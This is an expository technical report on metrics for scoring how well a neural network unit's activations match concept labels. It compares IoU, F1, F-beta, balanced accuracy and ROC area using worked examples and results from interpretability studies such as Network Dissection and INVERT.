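# Scoring how well a neuron matches a human concept: IoU, balanced accuracy, AUPRC and correlation

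## What is compared: a unit's activations and a concept's labels

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through layers of arithmetic, each of which produces many intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. They often claim that a single number tracks a concept people already have a word for, meaning that the number is high when, for example, a photograph shows a dog or a text mentions a year, and low otherwise. To support such a claim, they compare the number with labels that mark where the concept is present and summarize the comparison as a score. Possible scores include intersection over union (IoU), balanced accuracy, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) and the correlation coefficient.

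These scores can rank the same concepts differently. Yet earlier studies each relied on one or two metrics and typically gave no reason for the choice, according to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025). That paper puts 18 metrics and the evaluations of 19 studies into one notation, which uses only two lists of numbers.

### Units and their activations

A *unit* is any part of a network that gives one number, its *activation*, per input or per position within the input. A neuron is the simplest example. In a convolutional network, an image model that slides small filters across the picture, the usual unit is a channel, which is the output of one filter, with a value at each position. A unit can also be a direction, meaning a fixed weighted sum of the neurons in a layer. A linear probe is a direction that researchers fit to labelled examples. Oikarinen and colleagues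 leave out attention heads and other components that output more than a single number.

A single concept often describes a neuron poorly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, cite a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, they found another that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To address this, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations as many *features*, only a few of which are active at once. To compute a feature's activation, the autoencoder subtracts a bias from the layer's activations, multiplies the result by learned weights, adds another bias and replaces negative values with zero. The paper focuses on a run that turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features.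 A feature can be scored like any other unit, but its activation is zero on most inputs.

### The two lists

For *n* inputs, the unit's activations form a list *a* = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), and the concept's labels form a list *c* = (*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ). A label is usually 1 if the concept is present in the input and 0 if it is absent. Every score depends only on *a* and *c*.

Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit that responds only to pets has activations (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), where 1 means active. The labels are (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) for "dog", (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) for "pet" and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) for "animal". "Pet" matches the unit at every entry, so a usable score should rank it above "dog", which is too narrow, and "animal", which is too broad.

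An entry can be a whole input or part of one. In text, it is often a token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used one entry per pixel, enlarging each channel's coarse activation map to the size of the picture and comparing it with a mask drawn around the concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used one entry per image. The choice changes what counts as a match. A unit that responds to the sky around a flying bird can agree well with "bird" labels for whole images but hardly at all with labels for pixels.

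### Where the labels come from

Many studies take their labels from annotated data. Bau and colleagues merged several annotated image collections into one called Broden, which gave them 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. They acknowledge that, because this set of concepts is fixed, a unit that closely matches a concept missing from Broden will still score badly.

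Human raters are another source of labels. For each unit, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the Broden labels at the highest convolutional layer and 37% at the lowest. For descriptions written by people, the figures were 91% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attributed the low figure of 37% to Broden's limited set of low-level colours and textures. When several raters judge the same input, the label can be the fraction who saw the concept, which researchers round to 0 or 1 if the score needs binary labels.

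The third option is another model. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) takes its labels from SigLIP, an image-and-text model that estimates how far a concept is present in a picture, so no person has to annotate anything. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron in a language model and then predict from the explanation how active the neuron would be; the predictions play the part of labels. Model-made labels carry the model's own mistakes. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked by hand the test sentences that GPT-3.5 had helped them build and found over 95% valid, with most of the errors on concepts to do with spelling, because the model has no direct access to the characters inside a token. (Some studies instead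 generate new inputs from a prompt and use the prompt as the label.)

### Which inputs activate a unit, and what the unit does

Whatever the source of the labels, a score built from these lists tests which inputs activate a unit. It doesn't test how the unit affects the network's output, which can involve a different concept. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a language-model feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and finance but pushes the output towards war. Phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two, but labels for "business" would capture only what activates the feature. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a similar feature, which activates on "on" and certain verbs and whose main effect is to produce phrases such as "based on".

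Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 language models and identified the tokens in the output vocabulary that each feature's direction most promotes. Their input measure was how often the inputs that activate the feature contain those tokens. Their output measure was how much amplifying the feature raises the model's probability for those tokens. Few features scored high on both. Features in the first half of the network mostly scored high on the input measure and close to zero on the output measure, and the pattern reversed in the last third.

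Huang and colleagues gave the model prompts of the form "The year after Y is", replaced a neuron's activation with the one it had on a prompt with a different Y, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons passed the concepts in their explanations on to the output. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises the same objection to *Network Dissection*, that a match between a unit and a concept doesn't show whether removing the unit would change how the network handles the concept.

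A match can mislead even as evidence about inputs. Klotz and colleagues point out that a unit's activations may match a concept's labels because the unit responds to background cues or to something that tends to occur with the concept. They test for this by making pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped, and checking whether the matching units switch on or off accordingly.

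### The two-by-two table

Concept labels are usually already 0 or 1. Once researchers also classify the activations as active or inactive (Klotz and colleagues count anything above zero as active), each input falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the unit is active and whether the label is 1.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit active** | both | unit only |
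| **Unit inactive** | concept only | neither |

Four quantities follow from the counts in the cells:

- *precision* = both ÷ (both + unit only), the share of the unit's active inputs that carry the concept;
- *recall* = both ÷ (both + concept only), the share of the concept's inputs on which the unit is active;
- *base rate* = (both + concept only) ÷ *n*, the share of all inputs on which the concept is present;
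- *activation rate* = (both + unit only) ÷ *n*, the share of all inputs on which the unit is active.

Precision and recall have the same numerator, so recall divided by precision equals activation rate divided by base rate. If a unit is active on more inputs than the concept covers, its precision is lower than its recall. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives an example from sparse autoencoders, where the concept is a word's first letter. In 55% of the pairings of an autoencoder with a letter, the chosen feature covered nearly all of the letter's words (median recall 0.97) but was active on a set 2.7 times as large. A feature with those values has a precision of about 0.36. Such a feature seems to track something close to "this letter near the start of the word", which differs slightly from the labelled concept.

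If raters see only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, their answers can be used to estimate precision on those inputs, but not how often the concept appears when the unit is inactive.

### Two directions, and a clash of names

Statistics textbooks call two of the cells "false positives" and "false negatives", but which is which depends on whether the labels or the unit's activity is taken as the truth. In the *classification direction*, the labels are the truth and the unit predicts them, so "unit only" inputs are false positives. *Network Dissection* uses this direction, treating each channel as a predicted outline of the concept in the picture. In the *simulation direction*, the unit's activity is the truth and the label predicts it, so "unit only" inputs are false negatives: the unit was active, but the label did not predict it. The "both" and "neither" cells have the same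 names in either direction.

Oikarinen and colleagues call the choice arbitrary, and for some scores it makes no difference. For precision and recall it swaps the names. They use the simulation direction, as do Huang and colleagues, so a reader who moves between papers needs a translation:

| Quantity | Name here | Name in Oikarinen and colleagues and in Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the unit's active inputs that carry the concept | precision | recall |
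| Share of the concept's inputs on which the unit is active | recall | precision |

This report uses the names in the middle column for both papers' results. For example, Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons whose GPT-4 explanations had scored at least 0.8 in the evaluation by Bills and colleagues. They reported an average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50. In this report's terms, the neurons were active on an average of 64% of the test inputs that fitted the explanation (recall), and an average of 50% of the inputs that activated them fitted it (precision).

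Some work on sparse autoencoders calls precision "specificity". The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that Anthropic uses the term for the probability that a feature is relevant given that it activates. In ordinary statistics, specificity is instead the share of actual negatives that a test correctly classifies as negative.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 100,000 inputs and a unit that is active on 1,000 of them, an activation rate of 1%. Three labels compete to describe it. Label A is a partial match: it is on 1,000 inputs, and the unit is active on 600 of those. Label B is too broad. It is on 10,000 inputs, among them all 1,000 active ones, much as "animal" would be for a unit that responds to every cat and to nothing else. Label C is too narrow, like "black cat" for the same unit: it is on 100 inputs, and all of them are active. Side by side, the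 three two-by-two tables are:

| | A present | A absent | B present | B absent | C present | C absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit active** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 900 |
| **Unit inactive** | 400 | 98,600 | 9,000 | 90,000 | 0 | 99,000 |

From these counts come the following values, with plain accuracy in the last column.

| Label | Base rate | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
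| A (partial match) | 1% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.992 |
| B (too broad) | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.910 |
| C (too narrow) | 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.991 |

Anyone who looked only at precision would choose B, and anyone who looked only at recall would choose C. B has perfect precision because all its errors are false negatives, which lower only recall. C has perfect recall because all its errors are false positives, which lower only precision.

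Plain accuracy is the share of inputs on which unit and label agree: "both" plus "neither", divided by *n*. It counts both kinds of error, but it depends mostly on the "neither" cell, which holds at least 90% of the inputs in all three tables. A scores highest, but only by 0.001 over C, which misses nine-tenths of the unit's activity. A label that is never present would score 0.990, nearly the same as C and well above B. Accuracy can never fall below 1 minus the activation rate minus the base rate, so for this unit every label with a base rate of 1% scores at least 0.98, including one with no overlap at all.

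Accuracy can also change when the match between unit and concept does not. Adding another 100,000 inputs with neither concept nor activity raises A's accuracy from 0.992 to 0.996, while its precision and recall stay at 0.6. Oikarinen and colleagues also conclude from their experiments that the inputs that neither activate the unit nor carry the concept largely determine the accuracy score.

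## Set a threshold and measure overlap with IoU or F1

IoU and F1 measure how much the inputs that activate a unit overlap with the inputs that carry the concept, so a researcher first has to decide which activations count as active. Unlike plain accuracy, both scores leave out the inputs that neither activate the unit nor carry the concept.

### Choosing the threshold

*Network Dissection* sets a separate threshold for each channel, at the value its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of the positions in all images, and treats anything above it as active. Every channel then has about the same activation rate, whether it responds to something common or rare. The rule uses only the order of the activations, so it also works for units whose activations can be negative.

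Studies of sparse autoencoders usually count any activation above zero as active, as Klotz and colleagues do. This rule has no setting to adjust and lets the activation rate differ from unit to unit. It makes sense only if zero means "off", and what turns a feature off depends on the type of autoencoder. In a ReLU autoencoder, which replaces negative values with zero, each feature's activity depends on its own value alone. A Top-K autoencoder keeps the *k* largest values for each input and sets the others to zero. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* points out that a feature with a positive value can therefore be inactive because other features had larger values.

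A researcher can also tune the cut-off. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested scores on units with known concepts, they chose the top share that worked best for each score on a random 5% of the units, then reported results for the other 95%. Tuning and testing on the same units would have made the scores look better than they are. Each score still used one share for all the units in a test, and they remark that it is hard to find one share that works for all of them.

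### IoU and F1

In terms of the cells of the two-by-two table, the two scores are:

- IoU = both ÷ (both + unit only + concept only)
- F1 = 2 × both ÷ (2 × both + unit only + concept only)

IoU is also called the Jaccard index, and F1 is also called the Dice score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Both scores weight "unit only" and "concept only" inputs equally, so each has the same value in the classification and simulation directions.

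Each score determines the other. Write *I* for the "both" count (the intersection) and *U* for the three cells in the denominator of IoU (the union). The denominator of F1 counts "both" once more than *U* does, so F1 = 2*I* ÷ (*U* + *I*). Dividing top and bottom by *U* gives

F1 = 2 IoU ÷ (1 + IoU).

For the unit that is active on 1,000 of 100,000 inputs, the three labels score as follows.

| Label | Intersection | Union | IoU | F1 |
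|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (partial match) | 600 | 1,400 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| B (too broad) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| C (too narrow) | 100 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

A scores well above B and C on both IoU and F1, but its accuracy is only 0.001 higher than C's. B and C tie because B covers ten times as many inputs as the unit does, and C covers a tenth as many. Adding 100,000 inputs where no concept is present and the unit is inactive doesn't change IoU or F1, and a label that is never present scores 0 on both.

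F1 rises whenever IoU does. The two scores therefore rank any set of unit-concept pairs identically, and Oikarinen and colleagues report them as a single entry when comparing how well scores rank pairs. Averages over many pairs can still rank labelling methods differently, because F1 rises steeply at low IoU and more slowly at high IoU. For example, if one method gets an IoU of 0.5 on each of two units and another gets 0.9 and 0.15, the second has the higher mean IoU (0.525 against 0.5), but the first has the higher mean F1 (0.67 against 0.60). Compared with mean IoU, mean F1 favours methods that do moderately well on every unit. The formula converts a single IoU into an F1, but it can't convert a mean IoU into a mean F1.

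### How Network Dissection uses IoU

Once Bau and colleagues have a channel's threshold, they mark each pixel of its enlarged activation map as active or inactive. They add up the intersections with a concept's masks across the data set, add up the unions, and divide the first total by the second to get a single IoU. Images with large masks count for more in this score than they would in an average of per-image IoUs. The totals include only images with at least one label of the same category as the concept, such as "scene" or "material", because some of the collections merged into the data set lack labels for some categories.

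Bau and colleagues call a channel a *detector* for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04, which corresponds to an F1 of 0.077. If a channel exceeds this threshold for several concepts, they keep only the highest-scoring one. They summarize a layer by counting the concepts that have at least one detector. They report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the order of the networks stable.

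The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If a concept covers 0.5% of the pixels and a channel is active on the same share, the channel exceeds the cut-off once about 8% of its active pixels lie on the concept. That is about 15 times the overlap expected if the active pixels were random, so it is evidence of a relation, but nine-tenths of the channel's strongest activity can still lie elsewhere.

Bau and colleagues used the detector count to support one of their main findings, that single channels match concepts better than arbitrary directions in the same layer do. They replaced the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with random rotations, which are mixtures of the channels that together hold exactly the same information. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. IoU is reliable for this comparison because the threshold and the concepts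 stayed the same, but it is less reliable for comparing one concept with another.

### A fixed threshold puts a ceiling on IoU

The intersection of two sets can't be larger than the smaller set, and their union can't be smaller than the larger set. So IoU can be at most

(the smaller of activation rate and base rate) ÷ (the larger of the two).

With a top-0.5% threshold and a concept that covers 10% of the pixels, IoU can be at most 0.005 ÷ 0.10 = 0.05, even if every active pixel lies on the concept. F1 can be at most 0.095. In the worked example, B and C both reach their maximum of 0.10, while A could have scored 1 because it covers as many inputs as the unit does.

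For *Network Dissection*, this means that no channel can count as a detector for a concept that covers 12.5% of the pixels or more, or 0.02% or less. Between those limits, the precision that a channel needs depends on the concept's size. It is 8% for a concept on 0.5% of the pixels. Broden, the data set of merged annotations, gives every pixel one of eleven colour names, so colours cover 9% of the pixels on average, and at that size a channel needs a precision of 74%. (These figures assume that exactly 0.5% of the counted pixels are active. The actual rate can differ somewhat, because Bau and colleagues set the threshold before enlarging the maps and leave out some images for some concepts.)

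The ceiling can also decide which label a channel gets. Suppose the threshold makes a channel active on 0.5% of pixels, all of them blue and a tenth of them on aeroplanes. If "blue" covers 10% of all pixels and "aeroplane" covers 0.5%, "blue" gets an IoU of 0.05 and "aeroplane" gets 0.053, so the channel is labelled "aeroplane". The score for "blue" is low partly because the researcher chose a threshold that fixed the activation rate at 0.5%. With a top-10% threshold, the same channel might match "blue" almost perfectly.

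Dividing each IoU by its ceiling doesn't solve the problem. Any label that contains all of the unit's active inputs, or lies entirely within them, reaches its ceiling, so B and C would both score 1 and beat A, which would score 0.43. Setting the top share equal to each concept's base rate would raise every ceiling to 1, but the unit would then have a different set of active inputs for each concept. Counting every input with an activation above zero as active also leaves a ceiling, which varies between units. If a unit is active on three times as many inputs as the concept covers, its IoU can't exceed 0.33 and its F1 can't exceed 0.5. Comparisons between concepts are therefore hard to interpret without the concepts' base rates and the unit's activation rate.

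### Logical combinations of concepts

A unit may have a low IoU because no single label in the data set fits it. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for formulas built from several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their method scores each individual concept by IoU and keeps the best ten. It then combines each one with further concepts, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length.

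Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier trained to recognize scenes, again with the top-0.5% threshold. The mean IoU was 0.059 with single concepts, where the method is equivalent to *Network Dissection*, and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. One channel had the single label "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula covering bullrings, pitches, tennis courts and other sports grounds, but not football fields, raised this to 0.17, and the channel was found to respond to sports grounds in general. They inspected 128 channels by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones.

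A longer formula can also raise IoU without describing the unit any better. The search has more candidates to choose from, and each OR can enlarge a label that is too small, which raises the maximum IoU it can reach. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco warn of this in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023). They recommend reporting several measures together, including precision, which they call "activation coverage", and recall, which they call "detection accuracy". *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) chooses formulas by IoU and likewise reports both measures.

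These measures help explain the gain from longer formulas. When La Rosa and colleagues went from single concepts to formulas of three, mean IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.08, but mean precision only rose from 0.14 to 0.15 and mean recall from 0.15 to 0.18. A unit with a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 0.15 would have an IoU of 0.078, well above the single-concept average. So the single-concept labels must often have had high precision and low recall, or the reverse, as labels of the wrong size do. Much of the improvement seems to come from formulas whose size fits the activation rate better.

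Size alone can also produce a high IoU, because two large sets overlap a good deal by chance. Mu and Andreas also studied a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, and they counted a neuron in it as active whenever its activation was above zero. One neuron reached an IoU of 0.586, the highest among their printed examples for this model. Its formula required a noun in the first sentence and the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second, which must be true of most sentence pairs. Mu and Andreas class this neuron as not well explained.

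Testing every formula would take too long, so La Rosa and colleagues use the logic behind the ceiling to shorten the search. They use counts that are quick to collect to work out the largest intersection and the smallest union a formula could have. If the resulting IoU is too low for the formula to enter the current shortlist, they skip the exact calculation. This cut the average number of exact calculations per unit from 39,656 to 129, and the time from over an hour to under two minutes, with no loss of quality, because the estimate is never below the true IoU. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) includes a similar search guided by estimated IoU.

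### What a threshold discards

With a top-0.5% threshold, the score doesn't measure how a unit behaves below its strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's non-zero activations into five bands and searched for the best formula in each. One neuron responded to streets in every band, but in more specific contexts as its activation rose. Another had unrelated labels in different bands, such as windmills, closets and amusement parks. Of the 128 units they inspected, about 85% had unrelated labels somewhere in their range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found using only the top activations. La Rosa and colleagues caution that such judgements are subjective.

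The lower bands contribute at least partly to the network's predictions. Masking the activations in any one of the upper four bands changed between 11.6% and 13.8% of predictions, about as many as masking the top 0.5% of activations (12.9%), though each band probably contains far more activations. The lowest band had the least effect, at 9.7%, but the highest mean IoU, at 0.27 compared with 0.09 for the highest band. In that lowest band, 93% of the units had labels such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the search returned the same kind of label for untrained networks. Averaging IoU over bands, or comparing a low threshold with a high one, may therefore make these default labels look like better explanations.

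Changing the threshold also changes which concepts score highest. As La Rosa and colleagues widened the range of activations they counted from the top 0.5% to the top 50%, the best formulas contained more colours and fewer objects. This is what we would expect from the ceiling, since a larger activation rate favours larger concepts. La Rosa and colleagues argue that size can't be the whole explanation. First, colours became more common and objects less common even though their average areas are similar. This argument is weak if the areas are averaged only over images that contain the concept, because the average colour in Broden appears in 59,250 images and the average object in only 491, so their base rates are very different. Their second argument, which is stronger, is that equal shares taken from the top and bottom of the activations favoured different kinds of concept. Each concept has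 the same ceiling for both shares, so this difference must come from what the units respond to at different strengths.

Counting everything above zero includes the weaker activations, but gives them the same weight as the strong ones. Suppose a feature has an activation of about 5 on a dataset's 500 images of dogs, about 1 on its 500 images of boats, and 0 on everything else. With a threshold of zero, it is active on 1,000 images, and both "dog" and "boat" get a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. With a threshold of 3, "dog" would get an F1 of 1.

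Oikarinen and colleagues see the loss of magnitudes as a drawback. In their comparison on units with known concepts, scores that use the full activations did somewhat better than those that need a threshold, and they suggest that the discarded information is the reason. Klotz and colleagues discard magnitudes on purpose because they want each feature to stand for one concept. They regard a feature that separates several concepts only by how strongly it activates as not sufficiently disentangled. For them, 0.67 is the right kind of score for the feature with dogs and boats, but it would mislead someone who only wants to know whether the feature's activation can tell a dog from a boat. The two groups disagree about what a good unit is, so that question has to be settled before anyone chooses a threshold.

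### F-beta, for those who value precision more

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. F-beta adds a number β that sets their relative importance:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall).

With β = 1, this is F1. A β below 1 gives more weight to precision, and a β above 1 gives more weight to recall. In the worked example, it breaks the tie between B and C.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F-beta, β = 0.5 | F1 | F-beta, β = 2 |
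|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (partial match) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B (too broad) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| C (too narrow) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Klotz and colleagues favour precision because they match each concept to a group of features, which counts as active if any member is. They use groups because an autoencoder often splits one concept among several features. They build each group step by step, adding the feature that best matches the part of the concept not yet covered, and stop when the group's F1 no longer improves. Later features can cover images of the concept that earlier ones missed, but they can't correct an earlier feature's activity on the wrong images. Klotz and colleagues therefore suggest choosing each feature with a β of at most 1, and recommend 0.5.

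With a very small β, F-beta has the same weakness as precision alone. In the example, B, the label that is ten times too broad, overtakes A once β falls below about 0.28. Unlike F1, F-beta also depends on the direction of the comparison. Swapping the labels and the unit's activity swaps precision and recall, so a β of 0.5 in the classification direction gives the same value as a β of 2 in the simulation direction.

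## Use balanced accuracy or ROC area, and state which side is the truth

Balanced accuracy depends even more than F-beta on which side is treated as the truth. If the unit's activity is the truth, it can favour labels that are far too broad, and if the labels are the truth, it can favour labels that are far too narrow. ROC area, which extends balanced accuracy to predictors with more than two values, has the same weakness.

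### Balanced accuracy in both directions

Balanced accuracy is the average of two accuracies, one on the inputs that are truly positive and one on the inputs that are truly negative. Each class contributes half of the score, however many inputs it has. In terms of the cells of the two-by-two table:

- simulation direction: ½ × [both ÷ (both + unit only) + neither ÷ (neither + concept only)]
- classification direction: ½ × [both ÷ (both + concept only) + neither ÷ (neither + unit only)]

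The first term is precision in the simulation direction and recall in the classification direction. The second term is specificity in its ordinary statistical sense. Oikarinen and colleagues call the simulation version "balanced accuracy" and the classification version "inverse balanced accuracy".

For the unit that is active on 1,000 of 100,000 inputs, the three labels score as follows.

| Label | Simulation: positives | Simulation: negatives | Simulation: score | Classification: positives | Classification: negatives | Classification: score |
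|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (partial match) | 0.6 | 0.996 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.996 | 0.80 |
| B (too broad) | 1 | 0.909 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| C (too narrow) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.991 | 0.995 |

B scores highest in the simulation direction even though nine out of ten of its inputs don't activate the unit. The score divides those 9,000 errors by the 99,000 inactive inputs, so they lower the average by only 0.045. C scores highest in the classification direction even though it misses 900 of the 1,000 active inputs. The score divides those 900 errors by the 99,900 inputs without the concept, so they lower the average by less than 0.005.

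A label could be much worse than B or C and still score well. In the simulation direction, a label that covered all 1,000 active inputs and 40,000 others would tie with A. In the classification direction, a label that covered only one active input would score 0.995, the same as C to three decimal places.

The problem grows as the unit becomes less active. If a label includes every active input and covers *m* times as many inputs as the unit does, its score in the simulation direction is

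1 − (*m* − 1)*r* ÷ (2(1 − *r*)),

where *r* is the activation rate. A label that is twice too broad scores 0.79 if the unit is active on 30% of inputs, 0.995 if it is active on 1%, and 0.9995 if it is active on 0.1%. So the score is least useful for units that are rarely active, such as sparse-autoencoder features. (Oikarinen and colleagues reach the same conclusion by adding and removing labels artificially.)

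### ROC area

ROC area is the probability that the predictor gives a random positive input a higher value than a random negative input, counting ties as half. It equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positives above a threshold against the share of negatives above it, for every possible threshold. Many papers call this area AUC or AUROC.

ROC area needs no threshold on the predictor, but the truth has to be 0 or 1. In the classification direction, a researcher can use raw activations with binary labels. In the simulation direction, the activations need a threshold, but the labels can be graded, such as a model's estimates of how likely the concept is to be present.

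If the predictor is also on-off, ROC area equals balanced accuracy. Suppose it is on for a share *h* of the positives and a share *f* of the negatives. A random positive outranks a random negative with probability *h*(1 − *f*), and the two tie with probability *hf* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*). Counting half of the ties gives

ROC area = *h*(1 − *f*) + ½[*hf* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)] = ½(*h* + 1 − *f*),

which is the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives.

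Using the full activations makes a difference for the feature that responds strongly to 500 images of dogs, weakly to 500 images of boats and not at all to anything else. Its F1 for "dog" was 0.67 with a threshold of zero, but its ROC area in the classification direction is 1, because every dog outranks every other image. If the dataset has 100,000 images, however, "boat" gets 0.995, because each boat outranks 99,000 of the 99,500 images without one. The 500 dogs at the top of the ranking barely lower the score, even though they are the images that activate the feature most. (Researchers disagree about whether this makes ROC area unsuitable for rare concepts or whether AUPRC has the worse bias.)

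ROC area is also a rescaled version of *U*, the statistic from the much older Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether one group of values tends to be higher than another. *U* counts the pairs of one positive and one negative input in which the positive ranks higher, with ties counting half. With *n*₁ positives and *n*₀ negatives there are *n*₁*n*₀ pairs, so ROC area = *U* ÷ (*n*₁*n*₀).

### Informedness

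Some studies report informedness, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or *h* − *f* in the notation above. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it ranks labels in the same order as balanced accuracy. It is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. In the classification direction, A, B and C score 0.60, 0.10 and 0.99.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, used informedness to test claims that hidden units of image classifiers detect particular objects. For each of about 5,200 units in AlexNet, they tried every image class at every threshold and kept the highest informedness, which is the greatest height of the ROC curve above the diagonal. They compared this with an earlier measure, which takes the 60 images that activate a unit most and finds the share that belongs to the most common class. They concluded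 that the earlier measure was misleadingly high, because even the most selective units missed many images of their class, responded to many images of other classes, or both.

Informedness is low for units that miss most of a class, but it can stay high despite many false positives when the class is rare. Gale and colleagues used 721,536 images from 1,000 classes, or about 720 per class. A unit active on every image of its class and on 1% of the others would have an informedness of 0.99, yet about nine-tenths of the images that activate it would belong to other classes.

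### INVERT: choosing labels by ROC area

*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) uses ROC area in the classification direction to find labels for units. Its method, INVERT, needs labeled images but no outlines of where each concept appears. If a channel has a value at each position, INVERT normally averages those values into one activation per image.

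INVERT builds formulas step by step, as Mu and Andreas do, but ranks them by ROC area and includes the negation of each concept from the start. It is faster than their search because it combines one label per image instead of whole masks. Like other methods of this kind, it still needs a labelled dataset. *CoSy* (2024) notes this limitation and applies ROC area to generated images.

(The formula that Bykov and colleagues print gives ties no credit. For a feature that is zero on 99% of inputs, an unrelated concept would then score about 0.01 instead of 0.5. Anyone using INVERT on sparse-autoencoder features should count ties as half.)

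Bykov and colleagues noticed that the highest ROC area usually went to a single, rare class. They therefore let the user limit the size of a concept by setting a minimum base rate, α, and a maximum, β, which is never above 0.5. Without the maximum, a unit that responds less to dogs than to other things could get the label "not dog", because a negation's ROC area is 1 minus that of the concept itself.

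One unit in the image classifier ResNet-18 shows how much α matters. With a low minimum, its label was "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which covered 0.3% of images and had a ROC area of 0.96. Raising the minimum to 1% changed the label to a formula for public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, which covered 1.6% of images and had a ROC area of 0.82. If the broader label includes all the images of the narrower one, its remaining images have a ROC area of about 0.79. So the unit also responds to many of the vehicles that the first label leaves out, though less strongly. ROC area alone doesn't show which label is better, so in practice the label depends on the α the researcher chooses.

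Because ROC area is a rescaled Mann-Whitney statistic, INVERT can report a p-value with each label. Bykov and colleagues see this as an advantage over IoU, where the best label's score is often so small that it could be due to chance. In one example, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while all of INVERT's labels for the same unit had p-values below 0.005.

A low p-value is weak evidence that a label is good. The INVERT paper's ImageNet data had 50,000 images, 50 per class, and with that many, a ROC area of 0.58 is significant at the 5% level. The p-value is also valid only for a concept chosen in advance, whereas INVERT chooses the best of many. If a unit were unrelated to all 1,473 classes and broader categories in the data, about 74 of them would still pass at the 5% level by chance.

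Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on output units, whose correct concepts are known. For three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT found the correct class for 73% to 87% of units, while *Network Dissection* found it for 19% to 20%. On two models that outline objects in images, the methods were nearly equal (99% against 95%, and 95% each). The large gap on the classifiers isn't a clean comparison of ROC area with IoU, because the task suited a method that scores whole images. The classifiers' output units give one number per image, and the masks for *Network Dissection* came from rectangular boxes around objects. Each correct class also covered about 0.1% of the images, so the test couldn't show whether ROC area would find a broad concept.

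For hidden units, the label with the best ROC area often differed from the label with the best IoU. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, INVERT's single-concept labels had a mean ROC area of 0.90 and a mean IoU of 0.006. The labels with the best IoU had a mean ROC area of 0.84 and a mean IoU of 0.058. When Bykov and colleagues allowed formulas of two concepts, INVERT's mean ROC area rose to 0.997, but its mean IoU fell to 0.002. One likely reason is that combining concepts with AND can produce labels that apply to very few images, which a unit can easily rank near the top.

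Bykov and colleagues take such cases as evidence against IoU. In one, the label "ocean" had an IoU of 0 although ocean scenes were among the images with the highest average activation, and the label selected by IoU was "car". But the two scores were based on different summaries of the unit. IoU used only the positions with the strongest activations, while ROC area used the average over the whole image. A unit that responds moderately across an entire picture therefore does well on ROC area and poorly on IoU.

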